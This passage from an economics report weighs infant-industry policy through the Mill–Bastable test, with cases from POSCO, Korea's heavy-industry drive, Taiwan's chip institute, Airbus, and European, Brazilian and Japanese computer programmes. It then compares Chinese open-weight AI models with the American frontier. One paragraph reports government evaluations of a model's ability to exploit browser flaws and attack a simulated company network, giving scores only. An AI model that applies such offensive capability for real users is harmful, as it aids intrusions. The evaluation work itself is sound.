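Economists judge such support by the Mill–Bastable test. John Stuart Mill's part is that the industry must eventually survive without help. Charles Bastable added in 1887 that its later gains must exceed the cost of supporting it. The economist Arvind Panagariya explains in The 1991 Project's *Episode 2* that both sides have to be in present values, because money today is worth more than the same amount in twenty years. If support costs S a year for T years, and the country then gains G a year until year N, the industry passes when

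sum of S/(1+r)^t for years 1 to T < sum of G/(1+r)^t for years T+1 to N

where r is the yearly discount rate.

Take an industry that costs the government $100 million a year for ten years and then, without further help, brings the country $150 million a year for twenty years. The undiscounted gains are $3 billion against $1 billion of support. In present values, the case is much closer:

| Case | Cost of support | Later gains | Passes Bastable's part? |
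| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years of support, r = 5% | $772 million | $1,148 million | Yes |
| 10 years of support, r = 10% | $614 million | $492 million | No |
| 15 years of support, 15 years of gains, r = 5% | $1,038 million | $749 million | No |

The industry passes Mill's part of the test in every row because it eventually survives without support, but it fails Bastable's part if the country has better uses for its money or if the industry takes five years longer to mature.

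G is hard to estimate in advance. It should include the benefit to other firms that learn from the industry or buy its products. A government that fears a cut-off would also add a figure for security, and could make almost any project pass by setting that figure high enough.

### A steel mill that nobody would finance

In the early 1960s, South Korea's military government proposed an integrated steel mill, which makes steel from iron ore on one site. According to The Korea Times (2011), the World Bank and other lenders thought even a small mill was too ambitious, because they expected Koreans to struggle with the technology and buy too little steel. The government founded the Pohang Iron and Steel Company, now POSCO, in 1968 and asked for loans again. In 1969 the World Bank concluded that Korea had no comparative advantage in steel, meaning that the country would do better to import steel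 and make other things. The US Export-Import Bank also declined to lend.

The Bank was right about the obstacles. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, notes that Korea had no iron ore reserves, that a steel mill needed a lot of capital and skilled workers, and that Japan's Nippon Steel, the world's most efficient producer, already served the largest nearby market. The essay uses Korea's case to argue that middle powers should build their own AI models, which assumes that persistence will work in AI as it did in steel.

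Korea then turned to Japan. The two countries had normalised relations in 1965, and the settlement provided grants and loans for the mill. The Wilson Center's *Park Tae Joon*, a profile of POSCO's founding head, reports that Japan's Export-Import Bank also provided credit and Nippon Steel provided technical help. Korea therefore escaped dependence on imported steel by first depending heavily on Nippon Steel, with which it later competed.

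POSCO began building the Pohang steelworks in April 1970, with a target capacity of 1.03 million tons a year, according to the company's history. It finished the first phase in July 1973. A Korea University lecture puts the construction cost at $287 per ton, about half of what other steelmakers paid. *Technological Learning from Japan in the Construction of Pohang Steelworks* (Abe, 2025) examines how a company with no experience absorbed the technology so quickly. Each stage of production required different skills, from mixing the raw materials to finding bottlenecks (The Korea Times, 2010).

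By 1981 the World Bank was calling POSCO the world's most efficient steel producer. In 1985 POSCO's production costs were below Nippon Steel's and two-thirds below US Steel's, and in 1986 POSCO entered a joint venture to modernise a US Steel plant in California. Korea, which had imported almost all its iron and steel, now met most of its needs at home, according to *Pohang Iron and Steel Company Ltd*, a company history.

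On these results, POSCO easily passes Mill's part of the test. They don't show whether it passes Bastable's, because low production costs don't account for what the Korean state and its Japanese lenders contributed at the start. POSCO was also unusually lucky in its lender and, by most accounts, in its management. The Wilson Center profile repeats a story that Deng Xiaoping asked Nippon Steel to build the same mill in China and was told that China would also need a manager like Park.

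### Korea's heavy-industry drive

POSCO is only one company, so its success can't show whether the policy behind it worked. Lane's study covers the much larger programme that followed, the heavy and chemical industry drive of 1973 to 1979.

South Korea's industrial drive, like many sovereign AI programmes, began with doubts about the United States. In 1969 President Nixon announced that America's Asian allies would have to take more responsibility for their own defence. South Korea had no arms industry, and its early attempts at making weapons failed partly because the materials were poor. In January 1973 the government chose six sectors to support: steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. The planners borrowed much of the list from Japan.

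The main tool was cheap credit. State-directed "policy loans" made up half of all domestic lending and carried interest rates about 5 percentage points below those on ordinary loans. Firms in the chosen sectors could also get a five-year tax holiday and import their materials with little or no duty. These firms got no more protection from foreign competition than other industries did. The drive ended after President Park Chung-hee's assassination in 1979, and his successors dismantled most of the incentives.

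Lane compares 278 manufacturing industries from 1970 to 1986, about 100 of them in the targeted sectors. The method, called difference-in-differences, takes the change in the targeted industries and subtracts the change in the others:

effect = (targeted after − targeted before) − (others after − others before)

The subtraction removes anything that affected all industries equally, such as a boom in world trade. It gives the right answer only if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without the drive. In a second, less detailed dataset that goes back to 1967, the output of the two groups grew similarly before the drive.

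| Outcome | Targeted industries after 1973, relative to the others |
| --- | --- |
| Output | 128% higher |
| Employment | 64% higher |
| Value added per worker | 17% higher |
| Prices | About 10% lower |
| Chance of a comparative advantage in exports | 10.6 percentage points higher |

The less detailed data give a smaller gain in output, about 77 percent.

For the last row, Lane divides a product's share of Korean exports by its share of world exports. If ships were 4 percent of Korea's exports and 2 percent of the world's, the index would be 2, and anything above 1 counts as an advantage. Before 1973 the targeted industries averaged 0.4. Lane also compares Korea with countries at similar levels of development, in case all countries at that stage move into heavy industry. Korea was still 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to gain an advantage in the targeted products.

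Industries that bought a lot from the targeted sectors also grew faster, as one would expect if cheaper steel helped Korean shipbuilders and carmakers. But their prices had begun to fall before 1973, so the drive may not be the only cause. Lane finds little benefit for industries that sold to the targeted sectors.

Much of the gain in exports came after the drive ended, so anyone reviewing the programme in 1978 would have seen the spending but only some of the results.

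Lane acknowledges that the study leaves out the cost of the drive and its effect on the whole economy, so it doesn't apply Bastable's part of the test. It shows that the targeted industries pulled ahead and that investment elsewhere didn't fall. But investment elsewhere might have risen faster if half the country's credit had not been reserved for the government's priorities.

Kim, Lee and Shin (2021) reach a less favourable conclusion in *The Plant-Level View of an Industrial Policy*. They agree that output and labour productivity rose faster in the targeted industries and regions. Individual plants also improved in total factor productivity, which measures output against all the labour, capital and materials used. But total factor productivity in each targeted industry and region as a whole rose no faster than elsewhere, because too many resources went to the wrong plants. If a productive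 plant and an unproductive one both improve by 10 percent while the unproductive one triples in size, their average productivity may not rise.

Without this waste, productivity in the targeted industries and regions would have been 40 percent higher in 1980, according to the NBER research summary *South Korea's Industrial Policy* (2021). The researchers suspect that the chaebols, Korea's family-owned conglomerates, received more support than their efficiency justified.

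*The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy* (Choi and Levchenko, 2021) comes closest to a full Bastable calculation. It models an economy in which firms learn by doing and have trouble borrowing, and fits the model to data on individual firms. In the model, the benefits exceed the costs, and Korean welfare would have been 3 to 4 percent lower without the drive. Most of the gain comes from learning. An earlier draft put the gain at 22 to 31 percent, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the model's design.

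The three studies are compatible. The drive gave Korea large heavy industries that it probably wouldn't otherwise have had so soon. It involved considerable waste, but may have been modestly worthwhile overall. For a government that feared losing American protection, having the industries may have mattered more than the waste.

The gains were also concentrated in a few firms. According to an article on VoxDev, a site where economists summarise their research, the top three firms in each sector were on average 2.3 times as productive as the others in 1972 and 8.8 times as productive in 2011. These firms had lost most of their preferential treatment by the 1990s, so subsidies can't explain why they kept pulling ahead.

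### Taiwan and the chip licence

Taiwan began with a small purchase of old technology. In 1973 the government merged three laboratories into the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), and a year later the economics minister, Sun Yun-suan, agreed to spend $10 million on learning to make chips. ITRI signed a licence with the American electronics company RCA in March 1976. The licence ran for ten years and covered design, manufacturing, packaging, testing and production management, according to ISDP (2025), a Stockholm research institute.

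Taiwan Insight's *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan during the 1970s* (2024) recounts that some Taiwanese officials and Taiwanese American engineers objected that the state should create good conditions for innovation and leave manufacturing to companies. The planners went ahead. They rejected a turnkey plant, which a foreign supplier would have built and handed over ready to run, because they wanted Taiwanese engineers to understand every step.

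ITRI sent engineers to RCA for a year. One group studied chip design in New Jersey, another manufacturing in Ohio, a third quality control in California and a fourth equipment in Florida. They opened a demonstration factory in Taiwan in 1977. Within six months, 70 percent of its chips worked, compared with 50 percent in RCA's own factories, according to Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan’s Chip Dominance*.

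The technology was well behind the frontier. The smallest features on these chips were about 7 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) wide, when American companies had reached 3. According to Chang and Hsu (1998), in *The Development Strategies for Taiwan’s Semiconductor Industry*, the older process suited a beginner because it was reliable and well documented, and plenty of people knew how to run it. The chips were good enough for electronic watches, so the factory had something to sell while its engineers learned.

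In 1980 ITRI turned the demonstration factory into a company, United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), and gave it engineers. UMC broke even in November 1982, seven months after its first trial production. ITRI kept working on better processes, and the government spent NT$670 million (less than $20 million at the time) between 1979 and 1983 to shrink chip features from 7 microns to 3.

The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) followed in 1987. ITRI's president, Morris Chang, doubted that Taiwan could design advanced chips that would compete with foreign ones, but its factories were good. TSMC would therefore only manufacture chips that other companies had designed. The Dutch company Philips supplied money and technology, and ITRI supplied about 150 staff and rented out its laboratory.

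ITRI aimed for 15 percent of its staff to leave each year, and about 85 percent of those who left joined Taiwanese firms. A private company would have seen this turnover as a serious loss, but ITRI, a public institute, used it deliberately to produce the spillovers in the infant-industry argument. Taiwan also had a source of recruits that few countries could copy, since graduates could do their military service at ITRI, which brought in 400 of them a year.

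The companies eventually turned against ITRI. In 1990 it began a project to make chips with features smaller than one micron, which cost the government NT$7 billion. Many firms at first refused to pay to take part, though TSMC and UMC joined in 1992. UMC's chairman complained about subsidised competition, even though UMC had begun as an ITRI project. In 1993 the economics ministry cancelled ITRI's guaranteed annual budget.

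ITRI had other successes, but they don't fully explain Taiwan's growth. South Korea, Singapore and Hong Kong also grew quickly in these years, and Asterisk acknowledges that ITRI's contribution is hard to isolate. Taiwan also made bad bets. The government made biotechnology a priority in 1982, and the National Research Council's *21st Century Manufacturing* (2013) questions whether the modest results after thirty years were an adequate return.

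Taiwan never became self-sufficient in chips. TSMC still buys its most important machines from the Dutch company ASML and makes chips that mostly American customers design. But the dependence became mutual. Those customers can't buy most advanced chips anywhere else, so they would also suffer if they fell out with Taiwan.

### Did Airbus pay?

France and West Germany founded Airbus in 1970, and Spain and Britain joined later. The governments lent Airbus money to develop each new aircraft, which it repaid from sales, and they bore much of the loss if an aircraft sold badly. The first model, the A300, used American engines, so Airbus didn't have to master every part of an airliner at once. In 2003, Airbus delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time.

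Opinions differ on whether this was a good investment. Supporters point to the jobs, the exports and the lower prices that airlines pay because Boeing has a rival. Critics reply that no private lender would have offered such terms, and that European taxpayers paid for lower prices that airlines everywhere enjoy. They can also point to the A380, a giant airliner that Airbus stopped making in 2021 after disappointing sales. The World Trade Organization ruled that some of the loans were illegal subsidies and later, in a parallel case, that Boeing had received illegal subsidies too.

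Without Airbus, airlines might now have only one supplier of big jets, because Boeing bought its last large American competitor in 1997. Airbus clearly reduced Europe's dependence on American aircraft makers, even if it lost money by Bastable's standard.

### What the successes had in common

All of these producers learned from foreigners before competing with them. The Korean and Taiwanese planners emphasised training, and the engineers kept their skills when the contracts ended. Licensing alone can't explain how these producers escaped dependence, since some protected computer industries also licensed foreign technology and stayed dependent on it.

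Export sales then gave the governments a reliable measure of progress. Korean officials could direct cheap loans to a favoured company, but they couldn't make a Japanese customer buy its steel. Korea's heavy-industry drive aimed to produce half of the country's exports by 1980, and had passed that share by 1983. TSMC had to satisfy foreign customers who could take their designs elsewhere. Exports also let countries with small home markets build factories large enough to be efficient.

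The evidence is weaker for the common claim that these governments cut off firms that failed. Korea's export incentives did reward only firms that exported, but an assassination ended its heavy-industry drive for good and bad firms alike. Taiwan withdrew ITRI's guaranteed budget after its companies had succeeded, and kept funding biotechnology through decades of modest results.

The patience this required is easier to document. South Korea's POSCO took about twelve years after producing its first steel to undercut Nippon Steel. Taiwan licensed chip technology from RCA eleven years before TSMC was founded, and TSMC didn't lead the world in advanced chipmaking until the late 2010s. Few elected governments plan that far ahead, and both South Korea and Taiwan were dictatorships when they started.

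### How much can famous winners prove?

POSCO and TSMC are well known because they succeeded, but many projects that failed may also have had all of these features. Lane acknowledges that history has "no shortage of failures", and in VoxDev's *Manufacturing revolutions* describes the wider evidence on industrial policy as mixed and piecemeal, noting that firms seeking favours often undermined policies in Latin America and Africa.

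Studies that look at many industries have often found little benefit from government support or protection. Lane cites one from 1996 that found Japanese industries with more government support did not develop faster. Another from the same year found Korean industries with more protection had lower productivity growth. In Turkey, an early test found that costs fell no faster in protected industries than in others. These studies show only correlations, and governments may have protected industries that were already struggling. Lane's comparison is better, but it covers one country in one unusual decade.

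In the earlier numerical example, at a 5 percent discount rate, a successful project cost $772 million and brought in $1,148 million. If a failed project costs the same and brings in nothing, a government needs at least a 67 percent chance of success to break even. If it can recognise a failure and stop after three years, it loses only $272 million per failure, and a 42 percent chance is enough.

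A failure is hard to recognise that early. Korea's heavy industries, for example, took more than three years to gain most of their export advantage. ITRI could judge its progress sooner, because it could compare its share of working chips with RCA's within six months.

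## Why did protected computer industries in Europe and Brazil stay dependent?

Governments had less success with computers than with steel or airliners, although they used many of the same tools. In the mid-1960s, IBM's machines made up about 75 percent of the value of all computers installed in the West, and American companies together had 90 percent. France and Britain merged their small computer makers into national champions, companies that the state chose to supply the home market and compete abroad. West Germany backed Siemens. *High-Tech Europe* (Sandholtz, 1992) reports that American companies still held 81 percent of the European market in 1983, after some fifteen years of subsidies and orders reserved for domestic companies.

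### France and the Unidata alliance

France had two bad experiences with American suppliers in the 1960s. In 1964, General Electric bought half of Machines Bull, the main French computer maker. The US government also refused export licences for powerful computers that France's atomic energy commission had ordered from two American companies, IBM and Control Data.

De Gaulle's government responded in 1966 with Plan Calcul, a programme to bring French computer makers close to the level of their American rivals. The government merged two small firms into a new company, CII. It budgeted 450 million francs (about $90 million) for the plan but had spent about 640 million by 1970. Two later plans added nearly 2.5 billion francs by 1980.

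*Plan Calcul* (2022), a study of the programme's archives, finds that the planners wanted an ordinary industrial business, not an "arsenal" system in which the state finances a product, directs its development and buys the result, as it does with weapons. They ended up with an arsenal system anyway. When the government merged CII with another company in 1975, it promised 4 billion francs of public orders over five years, nearly three times the budget of the third plan.

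CII also depended on American chips. About a fifth of Plan Calcul's first budget went to French components, which CII was expected to use. But the French chips were less advanced than the American ones, and CII was already struggling to sell its computers, so it bought from American producers. Forcing it to buy French chips would have supported the French chip industry but made CII's computers worse.

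The obvious way for European governments to overcome their small home markets was to combine them. Siemens had built its large computers on licences from the American company RCA, so it needed a new source of technology when RCA left the business in 1971. CII offered to provide it, Philips of the Netherlands joined, and in July 1973 the three announced a common range of computers called Unidata. IBM had shown the value of such a range, since customers who outgrew one machine could move their software to a bigger one. Philips would make the smallest models, CII the largest, and Siemens and CII those in between.

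By 1975 Siemens and Philips were selling their machines, but CII was late, and the committees that ran the alliance were slow. The French government was debating whether to merge CII with Machines Bull's successor, Honeywell-Bull, which another American company now controlled, and in May 1975 it announced the merger. Siemens and Philips didn't want an American company inside an alliance meant to compete with American companies, and Unidata dissolved that December.

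French politics ended Unidata, but the alliance might well have failed anyway. The three partners together had only 9 percent of the European computer market, while IBM had over half the market in France, Germany and Italy. Sandholtz argues that governments cooperate on a technology only after they have given up on developing it alone, as they had with airliners before Airbus. In computers, France still believed in its national champion. The merged company, later called Bull, lost 1.35 billion francs in 1982 and kept losing money for the next two years.

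West Germany's experience also counts against the champion strategy. Siemens received about $1.3 billion of the $1.4 billion that the research ministry spent on computer and chip research in the late 1970s, but from 1978 it built its most powerful computers under licence from Fujitsu of Japan. Nixdorf, a German company that shunned government aid, chose to sell small business computers, a part of the market where IBM was weaker. By the early 1980s it had more than 10 percent of the European market for these machines and made a fifth of its sales in the United States. Nixdorf ran into heavy losses later in the decade, and Siemens took it over in 1990.

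### Britain's ICL

Britain started from a stronger position. In 1967 the firms that would form International Computers Limited (ICL) accounted for 45 percent of the value of computers installed in the country, and IBM for 39 percent. Technology minister Tony Benn persuaded the British firms to merge in 1968 because, he told the House of Commons, he wanted a strong British-owned company that could compete with the Americans (Hansard, 1968).

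The British government promised £17 million, of which £13.5 million was for research and the rest for shares (Hansard). Its later payments were larger, and the yearly figures in Hansard (1977) total £57 million between 1968 and 1976. This matches the £17 million plus the £40 million that Sandholtz reports for the 1970s. IBM is usually said to have spent about $5 billion on its System/360 range alone, so the British subsidy was small by industry standards.

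Public orders probably helped ICL more at first than later. It won 94 percent of central government's computer orders in its first year, while IBM's share fell from 32 percent in 1966 to 13 percent in 1968. Sandholtz reports that government and public corporations provided 40 percent of ICL's business in the 1960s, but government provided only 7 percent by 1977, after ICL moved into smaller machines. The Science Museum Group's *International Computers Limited*, however, describes ICL as tending to rely on large public contracts. Even so, ICL had many private customers by 1977, so captive buyers can't fully explain its problems.

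ICL's decision to replace its existing computers with an incompatible range did more damage. The merger had left it with two ranges that could not run each other's software. One of them, System 4, was similar enough to IBM's design to run IBM software. The new range, the 2900 series, was compatible with neither. Customers had stayed with ICL mainly to avoid adapting their programs. Now they would have to adapt them whatever they did next, and many adapted them to IBM's machines instead.

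ICL nearly collapsed in 1981, and the government guaranteed its loans. The company also needed a cheaper source of technology for new machines, according to Archives of IT, a British oral-history project. On 7 October 1981 it announced a collaboration that gave it access to Fujitsu's advanced chips. ICL's next large computers, the Series 39, contained 43 chips that Fujitsu had developed.

ICL and Fujitsu at first presented their deal as arm's-length to protect ICL's reputation as a British supplier. But ICL had little bargaining power because it could no longer build its best machines without Fujitsu. The British company STC bought ICL in 1984 and sold 80 percent of it to Fujitsu in 1990, and Fujitsu dropped the ICL name in 2001. ICL had once competed with a different American company, but Times Higher Education reported that by then it had decided to concentrate on services built on Microsoft's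 products.

### Brazil's closed market

European buyers could still choose IBM if they were willing to ignore their governments' wishes. Brazil's military government went much further, reserving the small-computer market for Brazilian companies from 1977 to gain technological autonomy, though it let two American firms, IBM and Burroughs, keep making large computers there. Brazil's annual output of microcomputers rose from 614 in 1980 to 183,000 in 1986, but nearly all were copies of American designs.

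Economists have unusually good evidence about these machines because a newspaper, Folha de São Paulo, published their prices. Luzio and Greenstein (1993), in *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry*, collected 2,461 prices for 513 models between October 1984 and July 1992. Comparing average prices would have been misleading, since a computer in 1992 could do far more than one in 1984. They therefore used a hedonic method, which estimates how much buyers pay for each feature. In simplified form, their equation is

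ln(price) = a + b₁·ln(memory) + b₂·ln(disk size) + … + g

where ln is the natural logarithm, the dots stand for other features and the model's age, and g is a separate number for each quarter. Their estimate of b₁ is 0.361, which means that doubling the memory raised the price by 28 percent. If g falls by 0.1 from one quarter to the next, a machine with identical features has become about 10 percent cheaper.

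Luzio and Greenstein then used a similar American study to estimate what the average Brazilian computer of 1984 would have cost in the United States. The estimate was 53 percent of the Brazilian price. Brazilian computers improved quickly, but they stayed three to five years behind international ones in what a buyer got for the money. By 1990 the lag was over five years.

The size of the price gap is less certain. Luzio and Greenstein conclude that a similar computer cost 70 to 100 percent more in Brazil. But their yearly estimates imply that the gap shrank from 87 percent in 1984 to 27 percent in 1988, which is hard to reconcile with a lag of several years. They converted prices at the official exchange rate, which the government sometimes froze while Brazilian prices were rising fast, so the dollar comparisons can change for reasons unrelated to computers.

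They also estimated what protection cost the buyers. If imports would have cut the price by a fraction k, and buyers spent S, the loss is

k·S·(1 + e·k/2)

The first part, k·S, is the money buyers would have saved on the computers they bought. The rest is the benefit from the extra computers they would have bought at the lower price. This benefit depends on e, the percentage rise in sales for each 1 percent cut in price. In 1984 S was $127 million and k was 0.466. If e is 1.5, an American estimate, the loss is about $80 million.

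| Year | Legal sales | Buyers' estimated loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1984 | $127 million | $80 million |
| 1985 | $384 million | $179 million |
| 1986 | $746 million | $277 million |
| 1987 | $644 million | $112 million |
| 1988 | $279 million | $68 million |

Buyers' estimated losses total $716 million, or a third of what they spent. Luzio and Greenstein (1995) lowered the estimate to nearly 20 percent of spending in the final version of their study. Some of that money went to Brazilian computer makers as higher profits, so the country lost less than the buyers did. But the estimate leaves out the harm to companies that put off buying computers or used worse ones.

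Brazil's computer makers stayed dependent partly because parts were expensive and the market was small. The law made them buy from Brazilian suppliers, whose basic components, such as transistors and picture tubes, cost two to five times the international price. Chips still came from abroad and were expensive to obtain. Ten companies made about 80 percent of legal sales, so even in the best year they can have averaged only around 15,000 machines each, far too few to spread the cost of designing a new computer.

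Brazilian producers sold mainly to large companies and public bodies, which avoided smuggled machines because inspectors could easily raid them. Individuals did buy smuggled machines, which by one estimate made up 65 percent of the market by 1991. The producers didn't export, so they rarely had to compete for customers who could legally buy something better.

Fernando Collor won the presidency in late 1989 after promising to open the market, and firms reacted before he had finished doing so. The dollar price of a given computer had been falling by under 5 percent a quarter, then fell by 15 percent. In Brazilian money, adjusted for inflation, the decline quickened less, from 6.6 to 9.4 percent. Firms closed their least efficient product lines, and some of the low prices may have come from companies clearing their stock. But the speed of the change suggests protection had let producers charge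 more than they needed to.

### Japan: compatible machines and a bad bet

Japan also protected its computer makers, and two of them became the largest in the world after the leading Americans. These are computing revenues from Sandholtz, in billions of dollars:

| Company | 1978 | 1983 | 1988 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | 17.1 | 36.5 | 55.0 |
| Fujitsu | 1.2 | 2.8 | 11.0 |
| NEC | 0.7 | 2.3 | 10.5 |
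| Siemens | 0.7 | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| Bull | 1.1 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| ICL (its owner STC in 1988) | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.4 |

In 1978 Fujitsu was only slightly bigger than ICL, but by 1983 it had pulled well ahead. The yen nearly doubled against the dollar between 1983 and 1988, which explains some of the later difference in size.

Japan had a larger home market than any European country, and its government used access to that market as leverage. The government let IBM manufacture in Japan only after IBM agreed to license its patents to Japanese companies. A state-backed leasing company bought Japanese computers and rented them to users, so the makers received their money early. In the 1970s Fujitsu and Hitachi chose to build large computers that ran IBM's software. A customer could therefore switch to Fujitsu without rewriting its programs, whereas ICL had asked its customers to rewrite theirs. This left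 the Japanese companies dependent on IBM's designs, and after a long dispute over copying, Fujitsu paid IBM hundreds of millions of dollars.

Japan's best-known success is the VLSI project of 1976 to 1980, named after very-large-scale integration, the packing of many thousands of circuits on one chip. The government paid roughly 30 billion yen of the project's 70 billion yen cost. Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba set up a shared laboratory to work on common problems, such as drawing finer patterns on silicon, but kept competing on the chips themselves. By the mid-1980s Japanese companies sold most of the world's memory chips.

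It is hard to know how much of this the project caused, because the companies did most of the research in their own laboratories, spent heavily on factories and were already gaining on the Americans. But the shared work had a clear target, since everyone knew that memory chips would need smaller features, and customers were waiting for the chips.

The Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982, had no such customers. Over ten years the government spent about 54 billion yen on computers that would reason by applying rules of logic, using many processors at once. The researchers did high-quality work, building working machines and largely meeting their technical goals, but the project had chosen the wrong technology. Ordinary computers were improving so fast that specialised ones soon lost their advantage, and few companies wanted to write software in the project's unusual programming language.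 In 1992 the government gave the software away.

### Quaero and the search for a European Google

European governments repeated parts of the Unidata story thirty years later. In 2005 France and Germany announced Quaero, a project to develop technology for searching text, pictures, sound and video, which the press presented as Europe's answer to Google. The French partners cared most about searching pictures and sound, while many of the Germans preferred to improve text search. Germany left around the end of 2006 and started its own programme, Theseus.

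France continued with Quaero, and in 2008 the European Commission approved €99 million of French aid for it over several years. Google spent about $2.8 billion on research and development that year. Government orders couldn't make up for the difference, because people choose their own search engine and pay nothing for it. Quaero ended in 2013 without a popular search engine, though it produced research on speech recognition, translation and image search. Exalead, one of its French companies, found business customers and became part of the software maker Dassault Systèmes.

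### What outlasted the products?

Defenders of these programmes argue that they had benefits beyond the computers themselves. Engineers learned to design complicated machines, and a country with its own producers could negotiate better terms with foreign ones.

ICL gives this argument some support. Our Computer Heritage reports that Fujitsu's British subsidiary kept many of ICL's staff, and that ICL still employed over 10,000 people in Britain in 2001. *UNIDATA Temoignages* (Marechal, 2026), a collection of memories from people who worked on a Unidata computer in Belgium, describes the project's influence on them as significant and long-lasting. But people who volunteer memories of an old project are probably those who got the most from it, and many would have had good careers elsewhere. *British Industrial Policy* (Hart, 1986) attributes Britain's better performance in information technology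 than in steel and cars to its strong universities, which suggests that the skills didn't depend on having a national champion.

In Brazil, the skills partly went to waste. Many engineers lost their jobs when the market opened, and Luzio and Greenstein say that those who stayed eventually became sales representatives for joint ventures with foreign companies. The country did gain bargaining power for a time. Beck finds in *Computer bargaining in Mexico and Brazil 1970-1990* that Brazil built its own technical ability and limited the influence of multinational computer companies for more than a decade. Mexico, with less ambitious rules, persuaded some of these companies to accept minority stakes in joint ventures. A government that wanted only better terms might have preferred Mexico's approach, which put less of a burden on computer buyers.

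Governments also tend to lose this kind of bargaining power when the domestic producer disappears. By the mid-1990s Philips had left the computer business, Bull was in financial trouble and ICL was barely profitable under Fujitsu, according to Tech Monitor. A European ministry could hardly threaten to buy from them if IBM or Microsoft raised its prices.

*Industrial policy in Europe since the Second World War* (2012) blames the poor results on the mistaken belief that a country needed to have certain technologies. That judgement is too sweeping for a country that had already been refused an export licence, as France had. But that doesn't mean buyers should pay for the remedy. Luzio and Greenstein suggest supporting research directly, which would have let Brazil train its engineers while its banks and factories used the best computers they could buy.

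## Do the conditions for catching up hold for AI models?

Europe's computer makers never came close to IBM, but several Chinese AI developers are now only months behind the American frontier labs. They narrowed the gap with fewer and worse chips than the American labs, and without a contract like the one under which RCA trained Taiwan's engineers. Their record is the best evidence on which of the old conditions for catching up still hold, and whether a country the size of South Korea or Canada could meet them.

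### How close have Chinese developers come?

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the gap by counting the days from an open-weight model's release back to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as well on a common index.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Released | Days behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | July 2024 | 71 |
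| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | December 2026 | 175 |

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is now the best open-weight model. On 3 December it scored 337, against 368 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. It was 93 days behind by then, because a month had passed since its release. Meta was about as close in 2024 as Moonshot is today, so the gap between open and closed models hasn't narrowed steadily. But Chinese companies have replaced Meta as the closest followers, and their best open-weight model is about three months ahead of the best American one.

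Other measures give longer lags. In April CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, a research group that tests AI systems, to compare the length of the tasks that models can finish, and finds a lag of about 4.4 months.

Hacking is a weaker area for the Chinese models. In July, UK AISI / CAISI gave Kimi K3 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and asked it to turn them into working attacks. It scored 32 percent, while GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, scored 24 percent. But Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which the leading models did in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. In an attack on a simulated company network, it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the top American models. It finished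 the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it six and seven times.

The testers called these results preliminary. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, so an attacker using the public versions would have got less help than the comparison implies.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. This is plausible because American labs' services refuse many requests for attack code, leaving rivals few good examples to copy. The British institute did find that open models had gained ground in hacking during 2026, as Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465*. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the current leader among them, is six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

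### Talent, money and a market of their own

DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had bought thousands of Nvidia chips before the US government restricted their sale to China. DeepSeek hired mostly young graduates of Chinese universities. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate in the United States, where he co-wrote well-known papers on language models. Alibaba, which also invested in Moonshot, could fund research from its shopping and cloud businesses. In February 2025 it promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years, much of it on data centres. By comparison, Japan's government plans to spend a little over $6 billion on domestic models over five years.

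The Chinese government has made AI leadership a national priority, as The Straits Times notes in *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). The government has put a lot of money into chips, including a 344-billion-yuan fund in 2024, and has left several companies to compete in developing models.

Chinese developers also benefited from their home market, where they have over a billion potential users to themselves because OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell their services in mainland China. Brazil's computer makers had a protected market too, but it was small and they charged high prices. In China, DeepSeek started a price war in May 2024, and Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by more than 90 percent. Few middle-sized countries have enough developers to keep the American leaders out and still have this kind of competition at home.

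### Published methods and private data

POSCO could not have built its steelworks without Nippon Steel's help, but an AI developer can learn a great deal from what others publish. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, used much of the design that DeepSeek had published seven months earlier. Moonshot trained it with a version of Muon, a method an American researcher had posted online. Woodward and Rogoyski recall the complaint in a Google memo, leaked in 2023, that the leading labs had "no moat".

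A follower relying only on public knowledge may be further behind the frontier than older estimates imply. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of published methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 12, and better model design and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44, or 1.9 times a year, compared with 2.83 times a year in Epoch's older estimate for the field. At the slower rate, the lag formula puts a developer with $15 million about 2.2 years behind the frontier instead of 1.8.

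The experiments used very little computing power, and some methods help mainly in large training runs, so the results probably understate how much a well-funded follower can gain. Moonshot can afford such runs, but many national projects can't. Openness therefore makes catching up easier for all followers, especially those with the most chips.

Developers are less open about data than about design, and data mattered more in Patel and Han's experiments. Mozilla found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined included the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The leading labs also buy training tasks under exclusive contracts, according to *Against Comparative Advantage*.

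Distillation gets round some of this secrecy, because a model's answers reflect the private data it was trained on. But the American labs are making distillation harder. Anthropic has cracked down on educational accounts and asks research organisations and start-ups for stricter proof of who they are. Kan and colleagues think that OpenAI and Anthropic might eventually stop offering their most capable models through an API, which would almost completely prevent distillation.

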